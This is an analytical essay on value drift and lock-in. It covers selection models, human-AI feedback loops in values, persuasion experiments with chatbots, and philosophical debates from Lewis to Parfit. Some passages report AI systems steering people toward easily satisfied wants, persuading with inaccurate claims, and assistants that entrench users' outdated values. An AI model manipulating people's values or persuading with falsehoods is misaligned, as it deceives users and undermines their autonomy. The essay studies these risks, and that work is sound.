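Suppose Marta and a rival each have wealth of 100 and earn 4 per cent a year. The rival cares only about growth and reinvests everything. Marta has several options:

| What Marta spends on orchards | Her share of their joint wealth in the long run |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the race is over | 50% |
| 0.4 every year, however rich she gets | 47% |
| A tenth of her income every year | Below 1% after 1,200 years, and still falling |

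In the first year, the second and third options cost the same. A fixed expense matters less as her wealth grows, and in the end it costs her about a tenth of what she would otherwise have had. An expense that grows with her income lowers her growth rate forever. Keeping a promise about one orchard is therefore cheap, even for a million years, but always spending a tenth of her income on orchards would eventually cost her almost everything she would otherwise have had. People's values can be independent of their competitiveness only if the costs of having those values are fixed or can be paid later.

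Waiting could be only a very small disadvantage in space. Marta could send out probes that behaved just like her rival's, with added instructions to plant orchards once there was nothing left to claim. If the instructions slowed each probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years, which is too little to matter. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Without that limit, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome.

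People can't postpone acting on some values so easily. Those who want every worker to be conscious and to enjoy the work would bear the cost in every task, and the total would grow with their economy. In Carlsmith's examples, somebody who refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that requires it, and somebody who has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that others can attack. *Technology will destroy human nature* similarly argues that AI systems that respect human life and property might lose to those that don't.

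Carlsmith thinks the toughest rivals would be "locusts", agents that value consuming resources and expanding as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Marta couldn't copy this strategy without destroying the places where she wanted to plant, and she couldn't bargain with the locusts because they want to burn the galaxy. Models by Robin Hanson suggest how such agents might come to dominate. Hanson (1998) argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Hanson (2008) assumed that after a million years of research, technology barely improves and is almost equally available to everyone, which would leave colonists few ways to get ahead except by behaving differently.

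Physics limits how much the locusts would gain from speed. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about 1,010 years to cover 1,000 light-years. At 99.9 per cent it takes 1,001 years, but needs about 3.5 times as much energy. Reaching 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and saves less than one more year. Locusts might still win by sending more ships instead of faster ones, or by attacking systems that others had already settled. One commenter on the talk thinks there is around an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so expects unrestricted competition with locusts to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is much less sure about the physics, and thinks the best futures would probably require limits on locust-like values despite the dangers of imposing them.

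Keeping values stable also has a cost. Marta has to check that every copy, employee and colony still cares about orchards, whereas someone who is happy for any successor to do well can skip the checks and experiment freely. If checking took 1 per cent of her income every year, her share would fall from a half to 1 per cent in about 12,000 years, which is a short time for anyone hoping to lock in values for millions of years. Error correction makes exact copies very cheap to check, so most of the cost might come from checking minds that learn. Whether someone should expect values to drift or to survive competition therefore depends on whether they expect these checks to remain a recurring expense or become almost free.

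Even if all these costs were negligible, selection might still favour some values over others. Christiano argued in 2013 that those who care most about the distant future will influence it disproportionately. In Marta's table, only a patient person would choose the first option. Ronya would spend on cake now, so values like her wish for it would tend to disappear, while Marta's concern for what happens after her death could survive. Christiano found this encouraging because he expected people's long-term values to be fairly close to his own.

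Crawford objects that fanatics care about the distant future too. In one of his models, people with good long-term values start at 1 per cent of the population, fanatics start at 0.2 per cent, and everyone else cares mainly about the present. The good group grows faster than the majority, but the fanatics grow faster still. The good group's share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose the growth rates for illustration and doubts that any fanatical group would keep growing faster than everyone else for ever. He thinks nobody has a principled way to estimate the real rates.

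## Models and experiments on people and AI systems shaping each other's values

People's values could drift even under a world government that had ended competition among its citizens. Suppose the government relies on a superintelligent AI system that faithfully gives people what they want. The system also writes their news, teaches their children and designs their medicines, so it influences what they want. It then serves the new wants, which changes them again.

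Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher, described this loop in *The Mutable Values Problem in Value Learning and CEV* (2023), a post that drew no comments. Dearnaley raised it again in February 2026 in *What's Your P(WEIRD)?*, which several readers disputed. The title plays on "P(doom)", researchers' slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

### A target that moves

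Dearnaley starts from value learning, an approach in which engineers give an AI system the goal of serving human values and let it learn what they are. But human values depend partly on upbringing, media and technology, all of which the system would affect. Dearnaley compares this to mounting a weathervane on a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points.

Goal-content integrity doesn't prevent this. The system can keep exactly the same goal while the things it aims at change completely, much as someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashions keeps replacing their clothes. It may even have a reason, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does, to steer people towards simple, easily satisfied wants.

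Dearnaley doubts that any AI system could do important work while leaving people's values alone, which would be the obvious way to stop the two from shaping each other. Chess programs, for example, changed people's attitudes to chess just by existing. It is also unclear which values the system should leave alone. Stone Age hunter-gatherers lived as humans evolved to live, but their cultures varied a lot and they had no views on modern questions such as gene editing. Nobody can survey people to find out what they would value today if AI didn't exist. If the system served the average of people's values over several decades, its influence on those values would still change what it serves, but more slowly.

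If people and AI systems constantly react to each other's values, those values could follow several patterns. They might settle, changing only when circumstances did. They might keep moving in one direction, for instance if people competed to be holier than their neighbours and the standard rose every year. They might swing back and forth. Or they might be chaotic, so that tiny causes had large and unpredictable effects. Chaotic values could still stay within familiar limits, as weather does within a climate. Without such limits, they could wander further and further from where they began.

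Dearnaley suspects that human values would drift. They might have around a billion dimensions, Dearnaley reasons, because the inherited part fits in the genome and most of the cultural part would fit in books. Inherited tastes and feelings currently pull cultures back when they stray, but gene editing could remove that pull. If a craze for blue cheese led parents to give their children an inborn love of it, the taste would outlast the craze, and the same could happen with loyalty or concern for animals.

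Most people might approve of each change when it came, as Marta approved of each pill, although people today would reject the eventual result. Dearnaley puts the chance of losing everything recognisably human in this way at roughly 50 per cent, but did not calculate the figure and admits it could be wrong. This would be less worrying if humanity were already spreading through space, because separate lineages would drift in different directions and anything worth keeping would probably survive in some of them. But Dearnaley expects people to learn to rewrite themselves long before they can settle other stars.

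### How far wandering goes

Suppose a society's values take one step of length 1 each year, in a random direction that doesn't depend on earlier steps. If values have very many dimensions, each step is almost exactly at right angles to the line from the start to the present position. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the start is therefore about √2 after two steps, √3 after three and √n after n. Getting ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long.

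Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference:

| How values move | Distance after 100 years | After 10,000 years | After 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The same, plus a steady push of 0.01 a year in one direction | 10 | 141 | 10,050 |
| Random steps, but each year 1 per cent of the distance is first undone | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The steady push is a hundredth of the length of a random step, but it eventually has a larger effect than all the random steps combined. A pull of 1 per cent a year towards the starting point would keep values within about seven steps of it for ever. Dearnaley's forecast therefore depends much more on whether any such pull survives than on how fast values change from year to year. Biology may provide one now, as Ben Garfinkel also thinks. Once people can edit their biology, the pull would have to come from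 something else, such as laws, records or a minority who had kept the old values.

The steps may not be independent either. Fashions often last for several years. If the correlation between one year's step and the next were 0.9, values would move about 4.4 times as far as in the first row. If people tended to react against each change, with a correlation of −0.9, values would move less than a quarter as far as in the first row.

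The number of dimensions hardly affects how far values drift, but it does affect whether they come back. Someone who wanders at random along a line or across a plane returns near the starting point again and again, but with a billion dimensions they almost certainly never return. We can't use the calculation to predict when values would stop being human, because nobody knows how large a step is or how many steps would be too many.

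### When drift ends in lock-in

Dearnaley expects values to stop wandering eventually, when they reach a strong attractor, which is a state that a changing system tends to enter and then stay in. For example, one generation might happen to dislike change so much that it edits its children to dislike change too.

Suppose values have a 0.1 per cent chance of locking in permanently each year. The chance that they can still change after t years is 0.999 to the power of t, so the chance of lock-in is about 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. The average wait is 1,000 years, and if values take one random step a year before lock-in, they will typically be about 32 steps from where they started when they freeze. Values would therefore drift first and lock in later, and the permanent values would be whatever people happened to hold at that point.

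This calculation assumes that the yearly chance of lock-in stays constant, that the years are independent, and that nobody ever leaves the permanent state. If the chance halved every 200 years, perhaps because people got better at spotting the danger, the total chance of lock-in would never exceed 25 per cent. The years are not independent for someone who doubts that permanent states exist, because each year without lock-in is some evidence that the next will be free of it too. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance that no such state exists, their estimate of the total chance of lock-in can never rise above 50 per cent.

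If a locked-in society had a 0.01 per cent chance of escaping each year, civilization would spend about 91 per cent of its time locked in, but each locked-in period would last only 10,000 years on average. That is far less than the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require for lock-in.

Dearnaley forecasts that values will wander without returning to where they started, but also that they will have a constant chance of locking in. These claims are in some tension, because if the space of values is too vast for wandering to lead back to the start, wandering may never lead to any other particular place either. A constant chance of lock-in makes sense only if attractors are common. They may be, since a dislike of change is a single trait that could accompany almost any other values.

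### Objections from readers

One reader of the 2026 post argued that facts change only people's instrumental values. For example, someone who wants everyone to flourish might exclude an ethnic group out of prejudice, then drop the prejudice after meeting its members. Their final values would not have changed. On this view, changes in final values are nearly always bad, and a sensible agent would refuse them. The reader thinks people should lock in their final values as soon as superintelligence arrives, and that a well-aligned system would work this out for itself.

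Dearnaley replied that people often can't tell which of their values are final. Thirst exists to keep people alive, but evolution made drinking feel worthwhile in itself. People also pay for drugs that weaken their appetite, a basic desire. The reader answered that these people are trading some pleasure now for better health later. This seems right, since their final values may not have changed. Dearnaley's example of religious believers is harder to answer this way, because many believers want to change what they want for its own sake. The objection is also about what a sensible agent would do, and people whose values drift may not be acting sensibly.

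The same reader and another commenter thought that a superintelligent system would foresee the loop and act on it. The reader said it could at least cure diseases, stop anyone from building a rival and then switch itself off, which would be much better than letting the future turn into a random jumble. But foresight helps only if the system's goal gives it a reason to change where the loop leads. If its goal is to serve whatever people want at the time, it has no reason to prevent a future in which people want something unrecognisable and get it. Dearnaley expects such a system to advise people carefully, help them carry out their decision and then adjust itself to their new values. Dearnaley accepts that the problem would probably be soluble if engineers thought about it beforehand and gave the system a different goal, and has also suggested a compromise that would hold only some of people's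 values constant.

A third reply was that values change for reasons, and the reasons may run out. People might revise their morality to remove contradictions, or because a new economy penalised their old habits. After they had dealt with these problems, their values would stop changing. In the random-walk calculation, the steps would get shorter. If each step were 1 per cent shorter than the one before, values would again never get much more than seven steps from the start. Dearnaley objects that much cultural change has no such reason behind it. For example, skirts get longer and then shorter again, and politics swings from side to side. The dispute is partly about whether final values change like fashions or like scientific theories, and they may well do some of each.

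### A model of assistants that hold people back

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, warns that AI systems might change people's values illegitimately or might prevent legitimate changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled the second danger in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

In their model, everyone has a personal AI assistant. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. For a single user, the equations are:

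change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, which moves V towards E. The assistant updates its picture of the user's values at rate λ. It also pulls the user towards that picture with strength α, since someone who keeps getting advice based on their old values may go on holding them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures the assistant's influence on the user. The full version adds random exploration and a pull towards the average values of the user's friends. The researchers simulated 1,000 users for 10,000 steps, representing each user's values as 60 numbers.

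If conditions change at a steady speed, the user follows at the same speed but some way behind:

lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, with their usual settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whose assistant has no influence (α = 0) is 20 steps behind. The lag grows to 40 steps at α = 0.1 and 120 steps at α = 0.5. They proved that the combined error of user and assistant always rises with α, so no fixed amount of influence is better than none.

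Users in the model stop using an assistant when its picture of them is inaccurate, but that picture is only 10 steps behind the user, whatever the value of α. A user and an assistant can therefore agree closely while both are badly out of date, and the user may not notice. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation, they suddenly made a large change to the ideal values. Users with α = 0.1 soon recovered, but those with α = 0.5 were still badly adapted and relying heavily on their assistants at the end of the run.

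These results follow largely from two assumptions. The first is that the assistant knows only the user's past, so it can never help the user catch up by pointing out something new. The second is that E is, by definition, the right place to be. If society were becoming crueller, the same lag would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this when they mention the erosion of human rights.

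They describe the danger as value lock-in, but nothing locks in permanently in the single-user equations. If conditions keep changing, the user's values eventually change just as fast. After a single sudden shift, the remaining gap keeps closing, eventually halving about every 14 steps with no influence from the assistant, every 32 steps at α = 0.1 and every 89 steps at α = 0.5. The assistant can therefore cause a long delay, which is much less serious than permanent lock-in.

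Society as a whole can slow down if its institutions follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues let E move towards the average user at a rate κ, in addition to changing for outside reasons. In the long run:

speed of change = outside speed / [1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ)]

If κ equals w, society changes at half the outside speed when assistants have no influence (α = 0), a third when α = 0.1 and a seventh when α = 0.5. This is called "double stagnation" because people hold back their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

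The same equations can represent Dearnaley's worry that, in a plastic world, people might no longer learn from practical life which values work. In that case, w would be zero. If users' values then took random steps, the assistant would reduce the distance they wandered to λ/(λ + α) of what it would otherwise be, which is a half at α = 0.1 and a sixth at α = 0.5. But the wandering would never stop. The assistant keeps updating its picture of the user, so it remembers only their recent values and can't provide the lasting pull towards the starting point that would prevent drift.

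Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should reduce their influence and update faster when users' values are far from E, the values that suit the times. This works well in simulation, where the program can read E directly, but a real assistant would have to estimate E from indirect signs. The model also leaves out generational replacement, so it describes at most one generation.

They also find that when people are strongly influenced by their friends and learn little from their own circumstances, everyone ends up near the average. Suppose values of +1 would suit one person best and −1 another. If they influence each other as strongly as they learn from experience, they will settle at +⅓ and −⅓. The assistants don't affect this result, because in an unchanging world their pictures of people's values eventually catch up. But if developers gave every assistant the same built-in values,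 that would draw different groups together even without social ties.

### Signs of a loop in real use

AI companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text that people write. People then read what the models produce and write more text, which becomes training data for the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop could eventually make a population converge on false beliefs. It presents a mathematical model, simulations, and an analysis of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In WildChat, the range of concepts in users' messages narrowed suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed narrower.

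This fits the hypothesis, but a new release can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. If more programmers started using it, for example, the messages would become more alike even if nobody's beliefs changed. Less varied messages also don't necessarily reflect less varied values.

Companies can't remove the feedback loop between people and AI just by filtering machine-written text out of their training data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that the remaining text comes from people whose behaviour AI has influenced. It describes the long-run consequences as unknown. They will depend, among other things, on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on the advice.

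### Putting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so designers should control that influence openly. They begin with three claims drawn mainly from psychology and economics: preferences have layers, from passing urges to lasting values; preferences change over time; and people partly construct them through interaction, including with tools.

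Their main equation says that the next state of the world, of a person's preferences and of the person's beliefs depends on the current state of all three, on what the AI system does, and on how designers have set up the interaction:

(x, θ, b) at the next step ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m now)

Here x is the world, θ the preferences, b the beliefs, a the system's action and m the design of the interaction. Ordinary methods leave preferences outside the equation, as a fixed target. Kanwal and Tran put them inside it, and ask the system to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

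- It should not create too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- The person should endorse the outcome when they look back on it.
- The system's total influence should stay within a budget.
- The person's factual mistakes should not get worse.
- When the system is unsure what somebody wants, it should keep that person's options open.

The paper presents a framework without data or simulations, and it doesn't specify numbers for any of these limits. Two of the limits, as written, would also miss some kinds of drift. The second measures the outcome by the preferences a person has at the end. An assistant that had talked Marta out of caring about the orchard would satisfy this limit, because by then she'd be glad to have sold it.

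The budget should detect that case, since it compares Marta's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching program, a human tutor. But the formula compares averages over all possible outcomes. If an assistant was equally likely to push Marta towards the orchard or away from it, the two effects would cancel out and the measured influence would be zero. The formula would miss the random wandering that Dearnaley fears for the same reason. Kanwal and Tran could fix this by measuring how far Marta's preferences moved in each possible outcome before taking the average.

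The choice of baseline is harder to fix, because it raises the problem of the magnet and the compass again. Kanwal and Tran discuss earlier work in which Carroll and colleagues considered requiring an AI system to do at least as well as inaction, as judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always meets this requirement, but often few other actions would.

### Trials of AI persuasion

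Researchers have tested one direction of this influence, from AI to people, in large experiments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, notes that nearly all the studies measured people's opinions immediately after they read the AI's text or talked with it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about an unrelated topic.

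Randomly chosen members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation. Further coaching, which included practice against the AI, raised their effect to 9.7 points. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points.

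The AI's advantage came from how much it could say. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, the average fell to about 12 and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very bad at telling them apart.

Later surveys show how much of the effect lasts:

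| Trial | Follow-up | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first row comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI. The second comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a trial on immigration with 5,198 participants. In that trial, a video of a human advocate was about as persuasive as the chatbot, and its effect faded at about the same rate. The three trials used different topics and models, so the rows don't form a single curve. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from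 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small, but people may talk to an AI system every day. If each conversation permanently moved someone 1.9 points and the shifts added up, ten conversations pushing the same way would move them 19 points. If the conversations pushed in random directions, it would take about a hundred to move them that far. Nobody has tested whether the shifts do add up, and a person who already agrees strongly has little room left to move. Still, the calculation suggests that one assistant with a consistent slant could move people much further than many assistants that disagree with each other.

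### From opinions to final values

As with the attitudes in the panel surveys, a change of opinion about a policy often reflects new beliefs about means rather than new final values. The trials mostly produced changes like this, if Hackenburg and colleagues are right that the AI persuaded people by giving them a lot of information. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for at least two months. That change need not involve final values either, because a person can stop believing that something happened without coming to want anything different.

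Behaviour isn't a much better guide to final values. In the last of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But the AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, which works best on people who already care about children. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour and, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, showed that an AI system's effect on what people say can be unrelated to its effect on what they do.

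*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question because it reports changes in moral values, not just political opinions. But a moral judgement can depend on factual beliefs. If a chatbot convinced Marta that her father had secretly hated the orchard, she might say that selling it was morally fine while still wanting to honour his wishes.

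Researchers could test whether a chatbot changes what people want or only what they believe. They could have it persuade people partly with invented claims, tell them a month later which claims were false, and then ask for their views again. If people went back to their old view, the chatbot had changed only their beliefs. If they kept the new view, it might have changed what they wanted, though some people may go on believing a claim after hearing that it is false. To find out whether a change in what people wanted counted as drift, the researchers would also have to ask them beforehand whether they would accept it.

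## Moral arguments about which values to hold fixed and who may decide

Asking people beforehand whether they would accept a change works only if they already exist, and most of the people whose values technology could shape haven't been born. The writer C. S. Lewis put this problem at the centre of *The Abolition of Man* (republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), a set of lectures he gave in February 1943 (Michelson, 2008).

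### Lewis's Conditioners

Lewis argued that each new power science gives us over nature belongs to particular people, rather than to humanity as a whole, and that they can use it on others or keep it from them. Someone who buys a plane ticket, for example, still depends on the airline, and other people may use planes to bomb them. If people use such a power to decide what their descendants will be like, the descendants have no say.

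Lewis argued that if one generation could give its descendants any character it liked, everyone born later would be weaker, however good their machines, because the earlier generation would have decided what its descendants wanted to do with those machines. Only a few members of that generation would hold this power. Lewis called them the Conditioners, and imagined a few hundred of them ruling many billions of people.

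Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, and Lewis was glad that they often failed. The Conditioners would have far better methods, but he cared more that they would regard conscience as a product and choose which kind to make. Older teachers passed on standards that they thought bound them too, as a bird teaches its young to fly. Lewis called these standards the Tao, a Chinese term he used for moral rules found in many civilizations, such as kindness, honesty and duty to one's parents.

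He then asked how they would choose. If they have to decide whether people should keep a sense of duty, they can't appeal to their own, because "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." The same goes for any idea of what is good. They can only follow their impulses, which depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather. Some may feel kindly towards the people they design, but unless they judge that kindness is good, they have no reason to strengthen that impulse rather than any other.

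Lewis therefore predicted lock-in for the conditioned, who would never revolt if the methods worked well enough, and drift for the Conditioners. If the Conditioners fix everyone's values and die without successors, people will forever keep whatever values the Conditioners happened to want at the time. If successors inherit their power, they can redesign the population whenever they feel differently, so the whole society would drift even though no ordinary member could start a change.

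Lewis also accepted that morality could change. He compared a good reformer to a poet who changes a language out of love for it and understanding of it. Such a reformer shows that a rule conflicts with something its own defenders consider more fundamental. This kind of change is closer to revision than to drift, since people who held the earlier values could accept the argument for it. But the argument works only if people share enough moral beliefs. Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, objects that cultures also differ a great deal and change over time, and that Lewis gave no evidence for one authoritative code. Lewis admitted that traditional moralities contradict each other in places, and thought nobody could prove first principles anyway.

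### Creating Bob or altering Alice

Carlsmith answers Lewis in an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that people alive today could be in something like the Conditioners' position, but denies that they would have only impulse to guide them. Someone who thinks values are just products of the brain can still love joy and hate suffering. If they could make themselves love cruelty instead, they can refuse because they foresee the suffering it would cause. They judge their values by those same values, but Carlsmith sees no confusion in that, because everyone has to judge from some point of view.

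This is goal-content integrity again, and it makes drift among the Conditioners less likely than Lewis thought. But it would protect bad values as well as good ones. Jordan recommends judging a change by everything one knows about oneself and the world. Someone thinking of deleting a taste for chocolate could ask where it came from, what part it has played in their life and what it might do later. But Jordan concedes that everything afterwards would depend on the person's initial state of mind. People could use the technology to become more benevolent or more ruthless, depending on which they already valued.

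Carlsmith also thinks Lewis failed to distinguish creating someone with particular values from changing the values of someone who already exists. Imagine a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewriting her brain while she sleeps, because Bob had no earlier values for you to override. Bob isn't a slave either, even if you knew in advance what he would choose, because he acts for his own reasons and nobody is threatening him. If you learned that some powerful being had created you because it liked your present goals, you would still be as free to quit your job as before.

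Designing someone's values need not enslave them, but it can still be wrong. One of Carlsmith's examples is a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. None of the copies would complain, yet Carlsmith regards this as a possible tyranny over the future. With people who already exist, it matters whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to and are free to leave. The method matters too. Carlsmith is happy for others to try to change his ethical views by arguing with him, but not by editing his brain. He thinks this objection would hold even if there were objective moral truths, just as Christians can believe their religion is true without endorsing inquisitions.

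In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that parents should not choose their children's genetic traits except to prevent serious illness, when they can presume that the child would agree. He reasoned that children who dislike how they were raised can argue with their parents and, as adults, revise what they learned, but they can't do this with a genetic design. Children designed this way may find it hard to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as their parents' equals, because their parents made a permanent decision about them that they could never make about their parents.

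Nobody chooses the genes they get by chance either, so one could reply that genetic design takes no choice away from the child. Habermas thought it mattered that design carries out another person's intention. A tall woman who hates basketball has no one to blame for her height if it came by chance, but she might blame her parents if they had chosen her genes to make her a basketball player.

Technological maturity would partly answer Habermas's objection, because a person's design would no longer have to be permanent. Suppose Marta designs a daughter who loves the orchard. If the daughter can remove that love when she grows up, she can reject the design, though she would be deciding with values her mother had given her. If Marta has also given her a wish never to change, she can't reject it. The objection is therefore strongest when the designers also lock their choices in, as governments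 might do with their citizens.

### The nobleman and his later self

A person can have a similar conflict with their later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he begs. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

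In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit suggests that the wife may feel her husband can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man, who in a sense is no longer there.

But if the older man is someone else, it is unclear what right the young one had to give away his inheritance. If they are the same person, the promise was made to the older man too, and he can now cancel it. The young nobleman seems to need them to be the same person when he gives the land away and different people when the older man asks for it back. He could avoid the problem by arguing that the land rightly belongs to the peasants. In that case his youthful ideals should win because they are right, whether or not they came first.

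Suppose the story is reversed. A young aristocrat despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them any land. At fifty he has come to care about them, and he asks her to release him. Many people who would want the wife in the original story to keep her promise would want this wife to break hers, so they can't be relying on a rule that the earlier self has more authority.

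The wife also has reason to ask how her husband changed. He may have learned that the peasants would have to sell the land at once to pay their debts, and found a better way to help them. In that case he still has his old ideal, but the document no longer serves it. If he has just grown used to being rich, she has better grounds to refuse.

With a pill like Marta's, the nobleman could make his socialism permanent without his wife's help, and his older self would never ask for the land back. This seems kinder than the document, which makes his older self live under terms he hates. But the pill also removes the only person who could have told him that the plan was a mistake. The peasants might have preferred wages, and a nobleman certain of his ideals might never ask them. With the document, his wife can at least hear both sides.

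### Testing the preference for present values

People may want to keep their values just because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to detect this bias. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each group could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred what they had, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

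The reversal test applies to anything people could increase or decrease. Under the test, someone who thinks that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences must also consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. Few levels can be best in this way, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. People who believe it is should be able to say why, and if they can't, they may be favouring the present level only because it exists.

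Bostrom and Ord consider four possible reasons to keep intelligence at its current level, and think none of them succeeds. Evolution may already have found the best level, the change may be too burdensome, the risks may be too great, or there may be no moral reason to create or become a very different sort of person. They address the second and fourth reasons with another thought experiment. A poison in the water will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison clears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water to prevent this.

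The test becomes less useful when the change would affect the value that people use to judge it. Suppose someone cares about strangers at strength 10. For every unit she gives them, she counts a benefit of 10, and giving *g* units costs her *g*²/2. Her score is:

score = 10*g* − *g*²/2

Her score is highest, at 50, when she gives 10 units. If an edit raised her concern to 12, she would give 12 units, which scores 48 by her present values. If it lowered her concern to 8, she would give 8, which also scores 48. Both edits look worse to her because she scores them by her present level of concern. The same is true of a miser whose concern is 2. By his present values, an edit to 0 or to 4 would lower his score by 2 points.

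Everyone can answer the reversal test this way, whatever they value, so the answer is no evidence that their values are good. The test is more useful if people judge the change by something else they care about. If they ask how much strangers receive, 12 is clearly better than 10. A person who believes in objective moral truth also has to explain the coincidence that Bostrom and Ord describe. It would be remarkable if the correct level of concern for strangers happened to be the one common in that person's own country and century.

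*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) argues that preferring what already exists isn't always a mistake. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a recipe that had done better in blind tastings, and customers were furious. If reasons depend only on what people want, those customers need not be irrational, because they might prefer the old drink even with full information. If some things have value in themselves, people may have reason to preserve those that already exist rather than swap them for slightly better ones. Marta could see her devotion to the orchard this way. This second argument would not help someone defend an old habit of cruelty, which has no value to preserve. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

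### A popular plan to end cruelty

Suppose nine in ten citizens support a plan to give every newborn a medically safe edit that prevents them from ever enjoying another creature's pain. Some objectors like being cruel. Others worry that the edit will weaken something useful, such as the nerve surgeons need.

The reversal test favours the plan, at least if people judge by the suffering of victims. Almost nobody would want to make children crueller, and there is no obvious reason to think the present amount of cruelty is the best. Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution doesn't provide such a reason, because a capacity for cruelty may have helped our ancestors reproduce while doing terrible harm. But their test deals only with consequences, so it doesn't settle whether the government has the right to decide.

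Carlsmith compares two cases of changing an existing adult's values. In the first, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it, since you would also be allowed to shoot him dead, but that you may not fire it at a neighbour who peacefully collects paperclips. Someone who enjoys imagining other people's pain but never hurts anyone seems closer to the neighbour. The government could therefore have a strong case for stopping cruel acts, but a much weaker one for changing the values of every adult who might enjoy cruelty.

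The newborns are harder to classify. A baby has no settled values for the edit to override, which makes the plan look more like creating Bob. But the baby already exists and might have grown up to object. If the parents edited embryos before choosing one to implant, it would be even harder to say whether they were changing a person or creating one. Habermas's test is whether we can presume the child's consent. Most people would probably be glad that an edit had kept them from enjoying cruelty, but they would be glad partly because of the edit.

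### Limits on change

Fixing the methods people may use to change their values is one way to avoid both freezing those values and letting them change freely. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that only a short list of approved processes could change. AI systems could enforce the list and block coups, secret editing and outside interference. If voting is on the list, the cruelty plan still goes ahead, because it has a large majority.

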